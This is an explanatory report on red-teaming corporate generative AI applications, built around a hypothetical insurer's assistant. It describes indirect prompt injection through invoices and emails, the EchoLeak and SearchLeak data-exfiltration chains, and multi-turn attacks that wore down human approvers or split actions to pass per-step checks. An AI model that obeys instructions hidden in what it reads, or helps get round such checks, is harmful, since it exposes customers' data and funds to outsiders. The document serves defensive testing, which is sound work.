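# Red teaming and runtime safeguards for generative AI applications in companies

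## How generative AI applications are built and how they fail

A generative AI application is a product that a company builds around a generative model by adding instructions, data sources, tools, filters and a user interface. Companies use these applications to answer customers, search documents, help programmers and act in business systems. The company that puts the application into use is the deployer, and the company that supplies the model is the model provider. Red teaming means trying to make the application fail, as an attacker might on purpose or a user might by accident, so that the deployer can fix the faults. The practice is older than today's chatbots. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft established its AI red team in 2018 and had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October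 2024.

A hypothetical insurer runs an online assistant that answers customers' policy questions from a document store, reads files they upload, looks up claims and can issue refunds of up to €200. It handles 50,000 conversations a day, so a fault that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 will appear about five times a day.

### The path of a request

Suppose a customer writes to their insurer that a pipe has burst in the kitchen, attaches the plumber's invoice and asks whether the policy pays. The insurer's software checks who is logged in. A guardrail can then inspect the message and the file. Guardrails are runtime checks that may block, change or escalate what passes through them.

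The software then assembles the prompt, the text the model works from. It opens with the system instructions, in which the insurer's developers tell the model to answer only insurance questions, rely on the policy documents and never refund more than €200. The customer's message and the text of the invoice follow. A search component adds passages from the document store that are relevant to the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and it lets a model answer from documents that were not in its training data.

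The model uses this text to generate either a reply or a tool call, a short structured request such as "look up claim 4711". Ordinary software reads the request, queries the claims database and appends the result to the prompt, and the model runs again. This cycle can repeat several times, and one of the tool calls may be for a refund. An application in which the model chooses and carries out actions through tools is called an agent. Another guardrail may check the final reply before the customer's browser displays it, along with any links and images it contains.

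By then the prompt contains text from at least four sources: the insurer's developers, the customer, the plumber, and the employee who typed notes into the claims database. Control over the parts is similarly split among several parties.

| Part | Who controls it | A fault that a test of the model alone would miss |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Deployer | The refund rule contradicts the policy wording |
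| User message | Customer, or someone who sent the customer a prepared link | The message contains a stranger's instructions |
| Uploaded files | Customer, and whoever wrote the file | An invoice contains hidden text |
| Document store | Deployer | Last year's policy terms are still in it |
| Model | Model provider | The provider replaces the version that the deployer tested |
| Tools | Deployer or tool vendor | The claims lookup returns any claim, whoever is asking |
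| Guardrails | Deployer, model provider or vendor | The filter reads messages but skips uploaded files |
| User interface | Deployer or software vendor | The reply window loads images from outside addresses |

The model provider may have tested the model thoroughly, but it did so without the insurer's documents, tools and customers. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model could help with creative writing or summarise patient records, and that the second use carries far greater risk. They also found that attacks on a model alone may not work against the finished product, and that testers who ignore the product's databases and input filters will probably miss important weaknesses. In one of their operations, testers first discovered an application's internal functions, then used an indirect prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions and extracted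 private user data. Testing the model alone could not have found this route, because the functions belonged to the application.

A more capable model is not necessarily safer. In tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following user instructions, which Bullwinkel and colleagues note may also make it easier for users to get a model to break its restrictions.

### Kinds of failure

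A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something its provider or deployer has forbidden, such as writing abuse in the insurer's name. Prompt injection is the use of instructions that override the application's own. In direct prompt injection, the instructions are in the user's message, as when a customer types text meant to override the refund rule. Direct injection and jailbreaking overlap, and many writers use the terms interchangeably.

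Indirect prompt injection hides an attacker's instructions in content that the application reads, such as an email, a web page or an uploaded invoice. A customer who attacks the assistant directly starts with their own permissions, whereas someone who plants instructions in a plumber's invoice gets the permissions of whoever uploads it, or of the claims handler who later asks an assistant to summarise the file.

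Data leakage occurs when the application reveals information to someone who isn't authorized to see it, such as another customer's claim, an employee's emails, or the system instructions. An injection can cause a leak, but so can the conventional software faults that web developers have dealt with for decades, all of which can also occur in generative AI applications. For example, if a claims lookup has no access check, a customer who mistypes a claim number can see someone else's claim.

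Ordinary users can also receive false or harmful answers without any attack. An insurer's assistant may promise cover that the policy excludes, or answer a distressed customer callously. Microsoft's red team therefore simulates benign users as well as attackers. For an insurer with 50,000 conversations a day, wrong answers to honest questions may well be the most frequent failure.

### Why a model does not reliably separate instructions from data

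SQL injection is an older, similar problem in software security. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and an attacker can type an SQL command into a form that expects, say, a name. Parameterised queries fix this by marking which part of the query is command and which part is value, so the database engine never executes the value, whatever the attacker types.

Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. A model receives its prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts which token is likely to come next. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that under the hood "there is only ever 'next token'". Models follow system instructions because training has made them likely to continue text in accordance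 with those instructions, and they can follow a sentence in an invoice for the same reason. Developers can train the model to give priority to certain instructions, or mark the invoice as data. Both measures help, but the underlying technology still does not distinguish instructions from data, so David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection.

Some researchers are trying to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model itself. An ordinary model represents a word by the same list of numbers whether the word belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the numbers for data, so that the model receives the two in different forms. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without dedicated safety training. However, the change does not guarantee complete separation, and it requires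 access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model over the internet does not have.

David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that has privileges and can be tricked into misusing them by someone who doesn't. The worst case is then whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. At the insurer, that means reading claims and paying out €200 at a time, which is why limits on the tools matter so much. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that can be solved once and then left alone.

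### A failure without an attacker: Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns a chatbot that gave a customer the wrong rule. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. Relying on the chatbot's answer, Moffatt booked two flights and applied in time, but got no refund. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

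Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. The page with the correct information did not excuse the airline, he reasoned, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

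Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the case does not prove that a generative model made the error. The case matters for its rule about responsibility, which does not depend on the technology. The ruling's legal weight is modest. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, though it is a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regards it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. A tester could have found the fault in an afternoon by asking the chatbot common customer questions and comparing its answers with the airline's own pages.

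### A failure with an attacker: EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches an employee's emails and files to answer questions. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through it by sending a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The attacker needed no account or malware. The email looked like normal business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search component could pull that email into the prompt along with confidential material. Copilot then put some of that material in the address of an image in its reply. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

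Microsoft had three relevant defences: a classifier for injection attempts, a filter that removed outside links from replies, and a browser policy restricting where images could come from. Each had a gap, and the researchers combined these gaps to get past all three. The model acted on text in an email, but that would not have been enough to send data out without the faults in the link filter and the image policy.

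Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the public learned of it on June 11. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. However, the data was taken by researchers, and Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, counted it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Willison explains that the danger arises wherever a system combines private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The insurer's assistant has the first two by design, and it has the third if its reply window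 loads external images.

The repair closed that hole, but a year later the same product had another. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published in June by the security company, describes a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search. This time the victim had to click once, on a link to a genuine Microsoft address that carried the attacker's instructions. The attack then exploited two conventional web faults, and the data again left in an image request, this time through a Microsoft service that the browser policy trusted. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has fixed it.

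### Criminal use of indirect injection

Researchers discovered both Copilot flaws, but evidence from 2026 indicates that criminals have started to attempt such attacks, mostly without much skill.

The broadest evidence comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page per 100,000 addresses. Customer-support agents were among the targets. Many of the injections were not criminal, and some came from site owners who wanted to protect their content or detect bots. In 5,200 experiments on 13 models, compliance with the injected instructions reached at most 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. That rate is low for a single page, but it is less reassuring for an insurer whose attackers can upload as many files as they like.

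Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports similar findings from monthly archives of two to three billion pages. Most injections were pranks, experiments or attempts at search promotion, and the few aimed at data theft were crude. Still, detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archives exclude most social media, and a scan of public pages cannot detect injections sent by email.

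Criminal intent is plainest in email attacks. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October. Each message carried a malicious attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions that could lead an AI assistant to present the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice with hidden instructions for the summarising assistant to add a false priority task of changing the supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

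Criminals who cannot write hidden instructions themselves can buy tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing them. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* found underground sellers offering these tools from about $150 a month. Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and says that most criminals still target people because that still works. This restrained assessment is somewhat more credible because Proofpoint sells email security and has a commercial interest in the threat.

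Hidden instructions can also come from a respectable business partner, so a deployer cannot assume that content from a reputable source is safe. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Chinese cloud provider, as an anti-abuse measure, had sent agents prompts seeking local data and operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud says it will stop.

### How red teaming differs from related work

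Benchmarking measures harms that somebody has already defined. It runs a fixed set of test inputs and reports a score, so that people can compare models or versions. Public benchmarks don't include a company's own rules, such as an insurer's policy terms or refund rule. Red teaming searches a particular product for failures that nobody has yet written down, and its findings can later become a benchmark.

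Penetration testing is an authorised attempt to break into computer systems, usually through conventional faults such as a missing access check. Red teaming a generative AI application requires some of the same skills, as SearchLeak shows. But a tester who looks only for break-ins would miss failures that don't involve one, such as a chatbot misstating the fare rules.

Guardrails are controls that run on live traffic, while red teaming is a test, normally of the whole application with its guardrails switched on. At Microsoft, the red team identifies the risks and the product teams develop the remedies.

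## Deciding what to test

Red teaming cannot cover everything that people might type into a generative AI application or upload to it, so a team with, say, two weeks to test the insurer's assistant has to choose what to test. It should list the harms that would matter, work back to the paths that lead to them and rank the results. It should then agree on rules of engagement and write down what will count as a violation, all before the first attack.

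### Starting from the harm

Microsoft's AI red team describes its operations with a threat model, a structured account of who could cause what harm and how. Bullwinkel and colleagues divide it into five parts. The system is the application under test, and the actor is the person the testers imitate. The third part, tactics and techniques, describes the attack. A tactic is a broad stage, such as reconnaissance, and a technique is a method, such as a jailbreak. The weakness is the fault that lets the attack succeed, and the impact is the resulting harm.

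In one possible attack, a fraudster sends the insurer's customers fake plumbing invoices with hidden instructions. The system is the assistant with its upload page, claims lookup and reply window. The technique is indirect prompt injection, followed by data theft through an image address. One weakness is that the reply window loads images from outside addresses, and the impact is that a stranger obtains a customer's claim history. Separating weakness from impact helps with the repair, because the insurer can block outside images even if the model still follows the hidden instructions.

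Impact comes last in this description, but Microsoft's testers start their planning with it. A team that starts from attack techniques may only collect tricks that work, and the product team must then work out whether any of them matter. Starting from harm makes it more likely that a finding concerns a real risk. To identify harms, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest asking what the application can do and where people will use it. The insurer's assistant can read claims, pay refunds and tell customers what their policy covers, and some customers will use it just after losing their home in a fire.

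Testers can also skip attacks that rely on abilities the model lacks. Large models can often read text in unusual encodings, so an attacker can use an encoding to disguise forbidden instructions. A small model may not understand the encoded text, so testing this attack would probably waste time, as would testing for dangerous knowledge that the model lacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote this in January 2025, and models have improved so much since then that these exceptions now apply mainly to the small, cheap models that companies use for tasks like sorting messages. The exceptions also end whenever someone replaces the model.

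The actor can also be a harmless user. A team that imagines only attackers may never test the assistant with an ordinary question about flood cover.

### Working back to the paths

The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), from the government-backed Japan AI Safety Institute, gives detailed instructions for the next step. Testers collect system and network diagrams and trace how the model's inputs and outputs connect to other components. In a joint session, the testers then name their areas of concern, data scientists and IT staff judge how feasible each attack is and how far the damage would spread, and product and risk managers estimate the harm to the business. The institute also recommends inventing user profiles to make it easier to imagine what different people would type and how a bad answer would affect them.

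The institute splits an attack on a model's defences into three stages. Harmful input must get past the initial checks or into a source that the application reads, the model must produce harmful output, and that output must get past any later checks and do damage. For the fake invoice, testers would check whether the hidden text survives conversion from PDF, whether the model acts on it, and whether the browser sends the data. If the attack fails, they know which stage stopped it. Recording that stage is useful, since an attack that failed only because the PDF converter dropped the hidden text may succeed once the insurer installs a better converter.

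Testers can check some stages without involving the model. *AI security testing*, from the OWASP AI Exchange, a project of the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), advises sending forged tool calls directly to the software that is supposed to check them. If testers send the insurer's refund tool a request for €5,000, they learn within a minute whether the €200 limit exists in software or only in the system instructions, where an injection could override it.

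### Ranking the scenarios

A scenario's rank depends on how much harm it would do and how likely it is. The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to assume that attackers know the published attacks, so the likelihood is high wherever an attacker can type directly into the application. For indirect injection, the likelihood depends on whether someone can get altered content into the application unnoticed, which the insurer's upload page makes easy. For agents, the harm is more severe the more the agent does on its own, and when the effect lasts into later sessions, can spread to other agents, or can't be undone. A severe outcome should stay on the list even if it rarely appears in tests.

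A rough calculation can correct a team's intuitions. If one in 10,000 of the insurer's conversations contains a false promise of cover, that makes about 1,800 false promises a year. If one in 50 of those customers relies on the promise and the insurer pays each of them €3,000, the yearly cost is about €110,000, the same as about 550 fraudulent refunds of €200. But a fraudster with a script could attempt 550 refunds in an afternoon, so the ranking of the two risks also depends on whether the payment system limits the number of refunds as well as their size.

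The insurer's plan below uses four levels of severity. Critical means outsiders or other customers obtain personal data. High means repeated financial loss for the insurer or its customers, medium means distress to individual customers, and low means embarrassment.

| Actor | Path | Harm | Severity | Test method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer with an honest question (no attacker) | The search component retrieves last year's policy terms | The assistant promises cover that the policy excludes | High | Policy specialists write 200 common questions with correct answers; testers ask each one in several wordings |
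| Customer who enters someone else's claim number | The claims lookup has no access check (conventional software fault) | The customer reads another person's claim | Critical | Log in as one invented customer and request another's claim directly from the lookup service |
| Fraudster with a customer account | Direct injection or persuasion over many messages | The assistant pays refunds that the rules forbid | High | Hold long conversations on a test copy; send forged refund requests to the payment tool |
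| Outsider who writes a fake invoice | Hidden instructions in a file that a customer or claims handler uploads | Claim data leaves through an image address | Critical | Upload marked files through the real upload page and watch outgoing network traffic |
| Bereaved customer (no attacker) | A long, emotional conversation about a death claim | The assistant replies callously | Medium | Experienced claims handlers play the customer and rate the replies |
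| Prankster | Jailbreak | The assistant writes abuse in the insurer's name | Low | Run an automated tool, then have a person review the results |

The access check on claims should be tested first, because one tester with two accounts can examine it in an hour and a failure would be critical.

### What lists of common risks can add

OWASP (2026) publishes a Top 10 of security risks for applications built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of generative model behind most chat assistants. The first three risks in the 2026 edition are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, and excessive agency, meaning that a model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the other seven as supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden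 context, weaknesses in the search index, and improper output handling.

The ranking is based mostly on opinion. Invicti, which sells security testing, reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that a vote among practitioners counts for three-quarters of it. The remaining quarter comes from 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 contained enough detail to classify. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record, and it finished seventh overall. Because the insurer's assistant answers honest questions all day, the insurer has reason to follow the incident record and give misinformation a higher priority.

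Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten if ranked on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may well be true, but the incident count would also be low if attackers rarely tried prompt injection or victims rarely noticed it.

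These lists are best for finding gaps in a plan the team has already drafted. The insurer's table, for example, doesn't cover unbounded consumption, although someone could run up the insurer's bill by sending long, expensive requests. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists seven concerns that every set of scenarios should address, including fairness. The table doesn't cover fairness either, so the insurer should also test whether the assistant treats identical claims differently when the customer's name or dialect changes.

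Working down a list from the top is risky because a team may run out of time before it reaches an important entry. Improper output handling is in tenth place, yet it includes software that automatically loads images named in a model's reply, which is how data left Copilot in EchoLeak. That attack also combined faults from several entries, and a team that tests each entry separately may not try the combination. The LLM list covers models that serve as components of an application. For models that act through tools, OWASP (2025) released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, and the insurer needs both lists because its assistant pays refunds.

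### The eight phases of OWASP's manual

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published in October, divides a red-teaming exercise into eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, explained the phases when OWASP released a draft for comment in July. The table follows that explanation and adds examples from the insurer.

| Phase | Work | At the insurer |
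|---|---|---|
| Planning | Set objectives, assemble the team, agree rules | Choose the scenarios and create test accounts |
| Reconnaissance | Learn how the application behaves and defends itself | Infer the model family from the way the assistant refuses requests |
| Surface mapping | Chart entry points, data flows and guardrails | Discover that employees' claim notes also reach the prompt |
| Exploitation | Carry out the attacks | Upload the fake invoices |
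| Persistence | See whether the effect outlasts the session or unlocks restricted actions | Check whether an instruction saved in a claim note affects the next employee who opens the claim |
| Impact assessment | Measure exposed data, reach and severity | Count the claims that one login can open |
| Reporting | Score results so that others can reproduce them | Report that the invoice attack worked in 7 of 50 tries |
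| Remediation | Give each successful attack a detection rule and a repeat test | Rerun the invoice attack before every update |

Impact comes sixth here, but this does not conflict with Microsoft's advice, because the team chooses which harms to test for during planning and measures the harm it caused after the attacks. A more serious limitation is that the sequence resembles a break-in. A customer asking about flood cover does no reconnaissance and does not try to persist, so the insurer will have to plan scenarios that involve no attacker partly separately.

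### Who takes part, and when

The Japan AI Safety Institute divides red teaming into 15 steps, from management's decision to hold the exercise to a check on the fixes. It says that whoever plans and carries out the attacks must be independent of the manager responsible for the application. That manager provides information and a test environment, helps set the scope, and later organises the fixes. Senior management oversees the exercise, and people who know the connected systems take part if the attacks could affect those systems.

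The institute also wants experts in the application's subject, such as doctors, nurses and medical lawyers for a health application. At the insurer, these would be claims handlers and the people who draft policy wording, because a security specialist cannot tell whether an answer about water damage is right. The OWASP AI Exchange puts more weight on technical skills, which the insurer also needs. It asks for knowledge of machine learning and attacks, plus search engineering if the application retrieves documents. Many faults in such applications are in access settings and file processing, and a tester would not find them through prompts alone.

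If the company lacks such testers, the institute suggests hiring a third party under a contract that covers confidential information, forbids subcontracting, allows audits where necessary and defines liability.

The institute recommends starting the risk analysis while the company is still planning the application. The first full exercise takes place before release, with enough time left for repairs. If the insurer waits until the week before launch, it will have to choose between delaying the product and releasing it with known faults. Testing continues after release, periodically and after changes to components such as the system instructions, the model or the defences.

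### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement state what testers may do, to which systems and when, and who can stop them. The Japan AI Safety Institute asks teams to agree in advance on stopping conditions, on whom to notify if something breaks, and on how to tell a real attack from the exercise. The insurer's rules might read:

- Testers use invented customers and claims. If a real customer's data appears, they stop, secure the evidence and call the data protection officer.
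- Refunds go to a test account that the insurer controls.
- Hidden instructions go only into files that testers upload themselves, never into emails to real plumbers.
- Testers respect the model provider's terms of use and its limits on the number of requests.
- One named manager can halt the exercise at any hour.
- Testers report a critical finding the same day, before they write the full report.

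Attacks on the live application could slow it down for customers or trigger its alarms, but a test copy may behave differently. The institute lets testers ask for temporary changes to monitoring so that the exercise does not flood staff with alerts. The OWASP AI Exchange, however, calls for the filters and detection to work as they do in production. The insurer can satisfy both by leaving the guardrails and logs on and redirecting the alerts to the test team. If it switches off a control, the report should name that control.

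The rules also set how much the testers know. In black-box testing they know nothing about the application's internals, like most outside attackers, and in white-box testing they have its design and instructions. The institute allows a mixture of the two, since a company that rents a model usually cannot see inside it. Keeping the insurer's system instructions secret from its testers has little value, because a real attacker may have months to discover them. Invicti quotes OWASP's advice to assume that hidden context "is discoverable".

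### Defining a violation in advance

An insurer should decide before testing whether it counts as a violation for its assistant to tell a customer that burst pipes are "usually covered". After the test, a product manager with a launch date has a reason to call the answer acceptable, and a tester who wants to show results has a reason to call it a failure.

Promptfoo's *OWASP Red Teaming*, a blog post from a maker of testing software, recommends involving people who understand the particular harm, such as public relations staff for brand damage. For false promises of cover, the insurer's lawyers might define a violation as any reply that states or implies that the policy pays for something the current terms exclude. They might add that telling customers to check the policy does not excuse the reply, since the tribunal in Moffatt did not expect customers to check one part of a website against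 another.

A definition of a data leak should specify where the leak begins. The OWASP AI Exchange counts it as a failure when the search component returns a passage that the user has no right to see, even if the model does not use it. For refunds, the insurer could count a forbidden payment as a violation if the tool accepts it, and log it as a near miss if the tool rejects it. To check a definition quickly, two people can apply it separately to 20 sample replies. If they often disagree, the definition needs rewriting.

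The plan must also set how many times testers try each attack. The Japan AI Safety Institute points out that models can respond differently to the same input, so an attack that fails once may succeed later. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore asks testers to report how often an attack worked rather than a single pass or fail result. The company will need these definitions again when it sets its release criteria.

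### How scoping goes wrong

A common mistake is to test the model without the rest of the application, often because the model's programming interface is ready months earlier. Tests on a copy of the whole application can also give misleading results. If the insurer's copy has an empty claims database and no working refund tool, testers cannot find the two most expensive kinds of failure. The OWASP AI Exchange calls for testing with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production.

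Teams also leave out connected systems, usually because another department or an outside company runs them. Suppose the assistant forwards difficult cases to claims handlers, who use a different assistant to summarise the files. A fake invoice could pass harmlessly through the customer's assistant but affect the handlers' assistant, which can access far more claims. If the testers are not allowed to test the second assistant, they should say so prominently in their report. The OWASP AI Exchange treats gaps in coverage as findings.

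Copying a generic list of harms makes a test plan look thorough but uses up the budget. Such lists often include requests for instructions for making something dangerous. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests asking how hard it would be for users to find the same information elsewhere. If an insurer's assistant repeats something that anyone can find with a search engine, the damage is mostly to the insurer's reputation. The insurer could instead spend the testing time asking the assistant about burst pipes, lapsed policies and flood exclusions, with a claims handler present who knows the right answers.

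## Testing by skilled people

Once the insurer has ranked its scenarios and defined its violations, skilled testers can start attacking the assistant. Unlike a fixed list of prompts, they can follow up an odd reply, change their approach and find attacks that the plan didn't include. The chip maker NVIDIA uses human red teaming to help decide whether to release models.

### From first contact to a hypothesis

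Testers begin by using the assistant as customers would, asking about a burst pipe, uploading an ordinary invoice and looking up a claim. They note which requests lead to a tool call, how the assistant words its refusals and whether its replies contain links or images. Then they ask it directly which tools it has and what rules it follows.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which sums up a year of attacks on deployed agents, reports that many of the most damaging attacks depended on details of the system's design. Testers often got those details simply by asking for them.

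Testers next form a hypothesis that a test could prove wrong. For example, they might predict that if a customer uploads an invoice with hidden instructions, the assistant will put claim data into an image address and the customer's browser will send it out. Testers can check each part of that prediction, whereas "The assistant may be open to injection" is too vague to disprove.

Hypotheses should concern the application as the developers built it. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultancy, describes a company whose leaders worried about model theft and poisoned training data. Their application used an outside provider's model, so they had no model to steal or training data to poison. Mandiant did find that the developers had stored chat history in the user's browser, where someone could steal or alter it without breaking into a server.

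Testers can start with the three weaknesses that NVIDIA's red team found most significant across dozens of applications. Some applications ran model-written code without isolating it. Others had document stores that let too many people read or add documents. In others, the reply window displayed images and links that could leak data.

### Probing over several turns

Testers usually need more than one message to find out whether a persuasion tactic works. For example, they might try to obtain a refund that the rules forbid by spending ten messages describing a payment failure that never happened before they mention money. They change one thing at a time and start a new session for each variation so that messages from earlier attempts don't affect the result.

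Microsoft's testers found such gradual attacks highly effective. Material they introduced early in a session influenced the agent's later decisions, and a series of small steps got past controls that checked each step separately. Most of the systems could not analyse a whole session.

Microsoft's testers got past human approval more consistently than any other control. They wore approvers out with requests, exploited agents that could choose when to ask for approval, or split an action into steps that each looked harmless. Microsoft publishes no counts, so this finding can guide where testers look but is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed elsewhere. If the insurer had claims handlers approve refunds, testers would check whether a handler still reads the fortieth request of the afternoon, and whether the approval screen shows the actual payment request or the model's description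 of it.

### Combining weaknesses

As in EchoLeak, minor faults in different components can add up to a serious one. *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes Mandiant's pre-launch test of a banking chatbot. The testers found an exposed server address and used SQL injection to take control of the database server. The user's side of the application also sent the chat history back to the server in an easily edited form. The testers added false messages that appeared to come from the system, and the model treated them as genuine. They could then make unauthorised changes to accounts.

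Daniels and Muneer recommend two fixes that don't involve the model: signing the history cryptographically so that the server can detect changes, and discarding any system-level message that comes from the user interface.

Mandiant's testers found other combinations of flaws in 2025. In one test, they entered script code into a chatbot, which cleaned it properly before replying. But when they asked the chatbot to summarise the application's log, a browser on the server loaded the original code from the log and gave them access to other cloud resources. Someone working through a prompt list would have recorded the first reply as a pass and moved on. In another test, a missing permission check let the testers save instructions in someone else's user profile. The agent then emailed them private data every time that user logged in.

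Mandiant sells these tests and chooses which cases to publish, so its reports don't show how common the faults are. They do give the insurer's testers specific things to try, such as checking whether the assistant's logs or claim notes are ever fed back into a model and, if so, whether anything cleans them first.

### Three cases from Microsoft

Three of the case studies that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe illustrate what a list of prompts would miss.

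In one exercise, testers looked at possible harm to users' mental health. They played users in distress, including people who expressed depressive thoughts or an intention to harm themselves, and held conversations of several turns with a chatbot. Tests based on a prompt list usually score one reply at a time, but every reply can be acceptable while the conversation as a whole leaves a grieving person feeling dismissed. Judging the whole conversation takes someone who can imagine being the user. The insurer's bereavement scenario needs the same kind of testing.

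Another operation examined whether an image generator reproduced gender stereotypes. Testers wrote prompts that put people in everyday situations, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without stating anyone's gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. Stereotyping of this kind appears only in the proportions across many images, so a test that passes or fails each image separately would miss it, because no single picture of a male boss is a violation. The insurer's fairness test likewise needs to run the same claim many times under each name.

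In the remaining case, an application that used generative AI to process video contained an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video component. Without using a prompt, an attacker could upload a specially made video file and make the company's server send requests to internal resources that outsiders cannot reach, a fault known as server-side request forgery. The usual remedy is to update the component and cut it off from the internal network. The insurer's assistant doesn't process video, but it does convert PDFs, so the converter is worth checking in the same way.

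### Knowledge that security testers lack

Some failures are visible only to people who know the subject, the language or the customers. In early 2025, Microsoft judged that language models could assess whether a reply contains hate speech but were less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, where it used experts. Models have improved since, but even a very capable one will not know how the insurer's claims department has interpreted "gradual seepage" for the past ten years unless somebody has written it down.

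Native speakers notice other problems. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator IMDA, covers an exercise in late 2024 in which people from nine Asian countries tested four models for cultural stereotypes in English and their own languages. Campaign Asia reports that nearly 70% of the bias incidents occurred in regional languages and that 86.1% took only a single prompt. The regional-language share also depends on how much testing took place in each language, and the models are now old. The single-prompt figure suggests that ordinary use was enough to expose the bias once native speakers were looking for it.

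Microsoft's results were more encouraging. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch and found that refusals carried over surprisingly well from English to the other languages. Both sets of results can be true, since a model can refuse dangerous requests in Spanish and still repeat a local stereotype its developers don't know.

Companies also need local people to decide what counts as harmful. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* recommends consultation to set the threshold in each country, and the organisers worked with the testers to identify each country's three main bias concerns. If the insurer sells policies in Turkish and Polish, it needs testers who are native speakers of those languages and a claims specialist who can judge whether a translated answer still matches the policy.

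However, experts cannot stand in for users. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. One worked on a therapy chatbot for which psychologists had contributed standard questionnaires. The questionnaires were sound, but users became impatient or confused when a chatbot administered them. Similarly, a claims handler playing a customer may ask clearer questions than a customer whose kitchen has just flooded, so the insurer should also recruit testers who have never read an insurance policy.

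Testers who work closely with developers can have a different blind spot. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults in those same places and become less creative. Other testers spent their time checking whether a model would produce words from an official list, in one case a list of four to five thousand entries. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience and several were university researchers, so the study shows how such problems arise but not how common they are.

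Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, compare AI red teaming to the early days of social media companies, whose employees judged harmful content by instinct and underestimated harms to women and minorities. At the insurer, developers who always upload tidy, typed invoices may not think to try a photograph of a crumpled one. Outside testers can help, though they need time to learn the business.

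### Protecting the testers

Testing for abuse, violence or self-harm can hurt the people who do it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) points out that red-teamers, unlike content moderators, help create the disturbing material they see, often while playing someone cruel. The paper cites interviews in which red-teamers described guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts. In an Anthropic study that measured testers' wellbeing, however, participants felt positive about the work.

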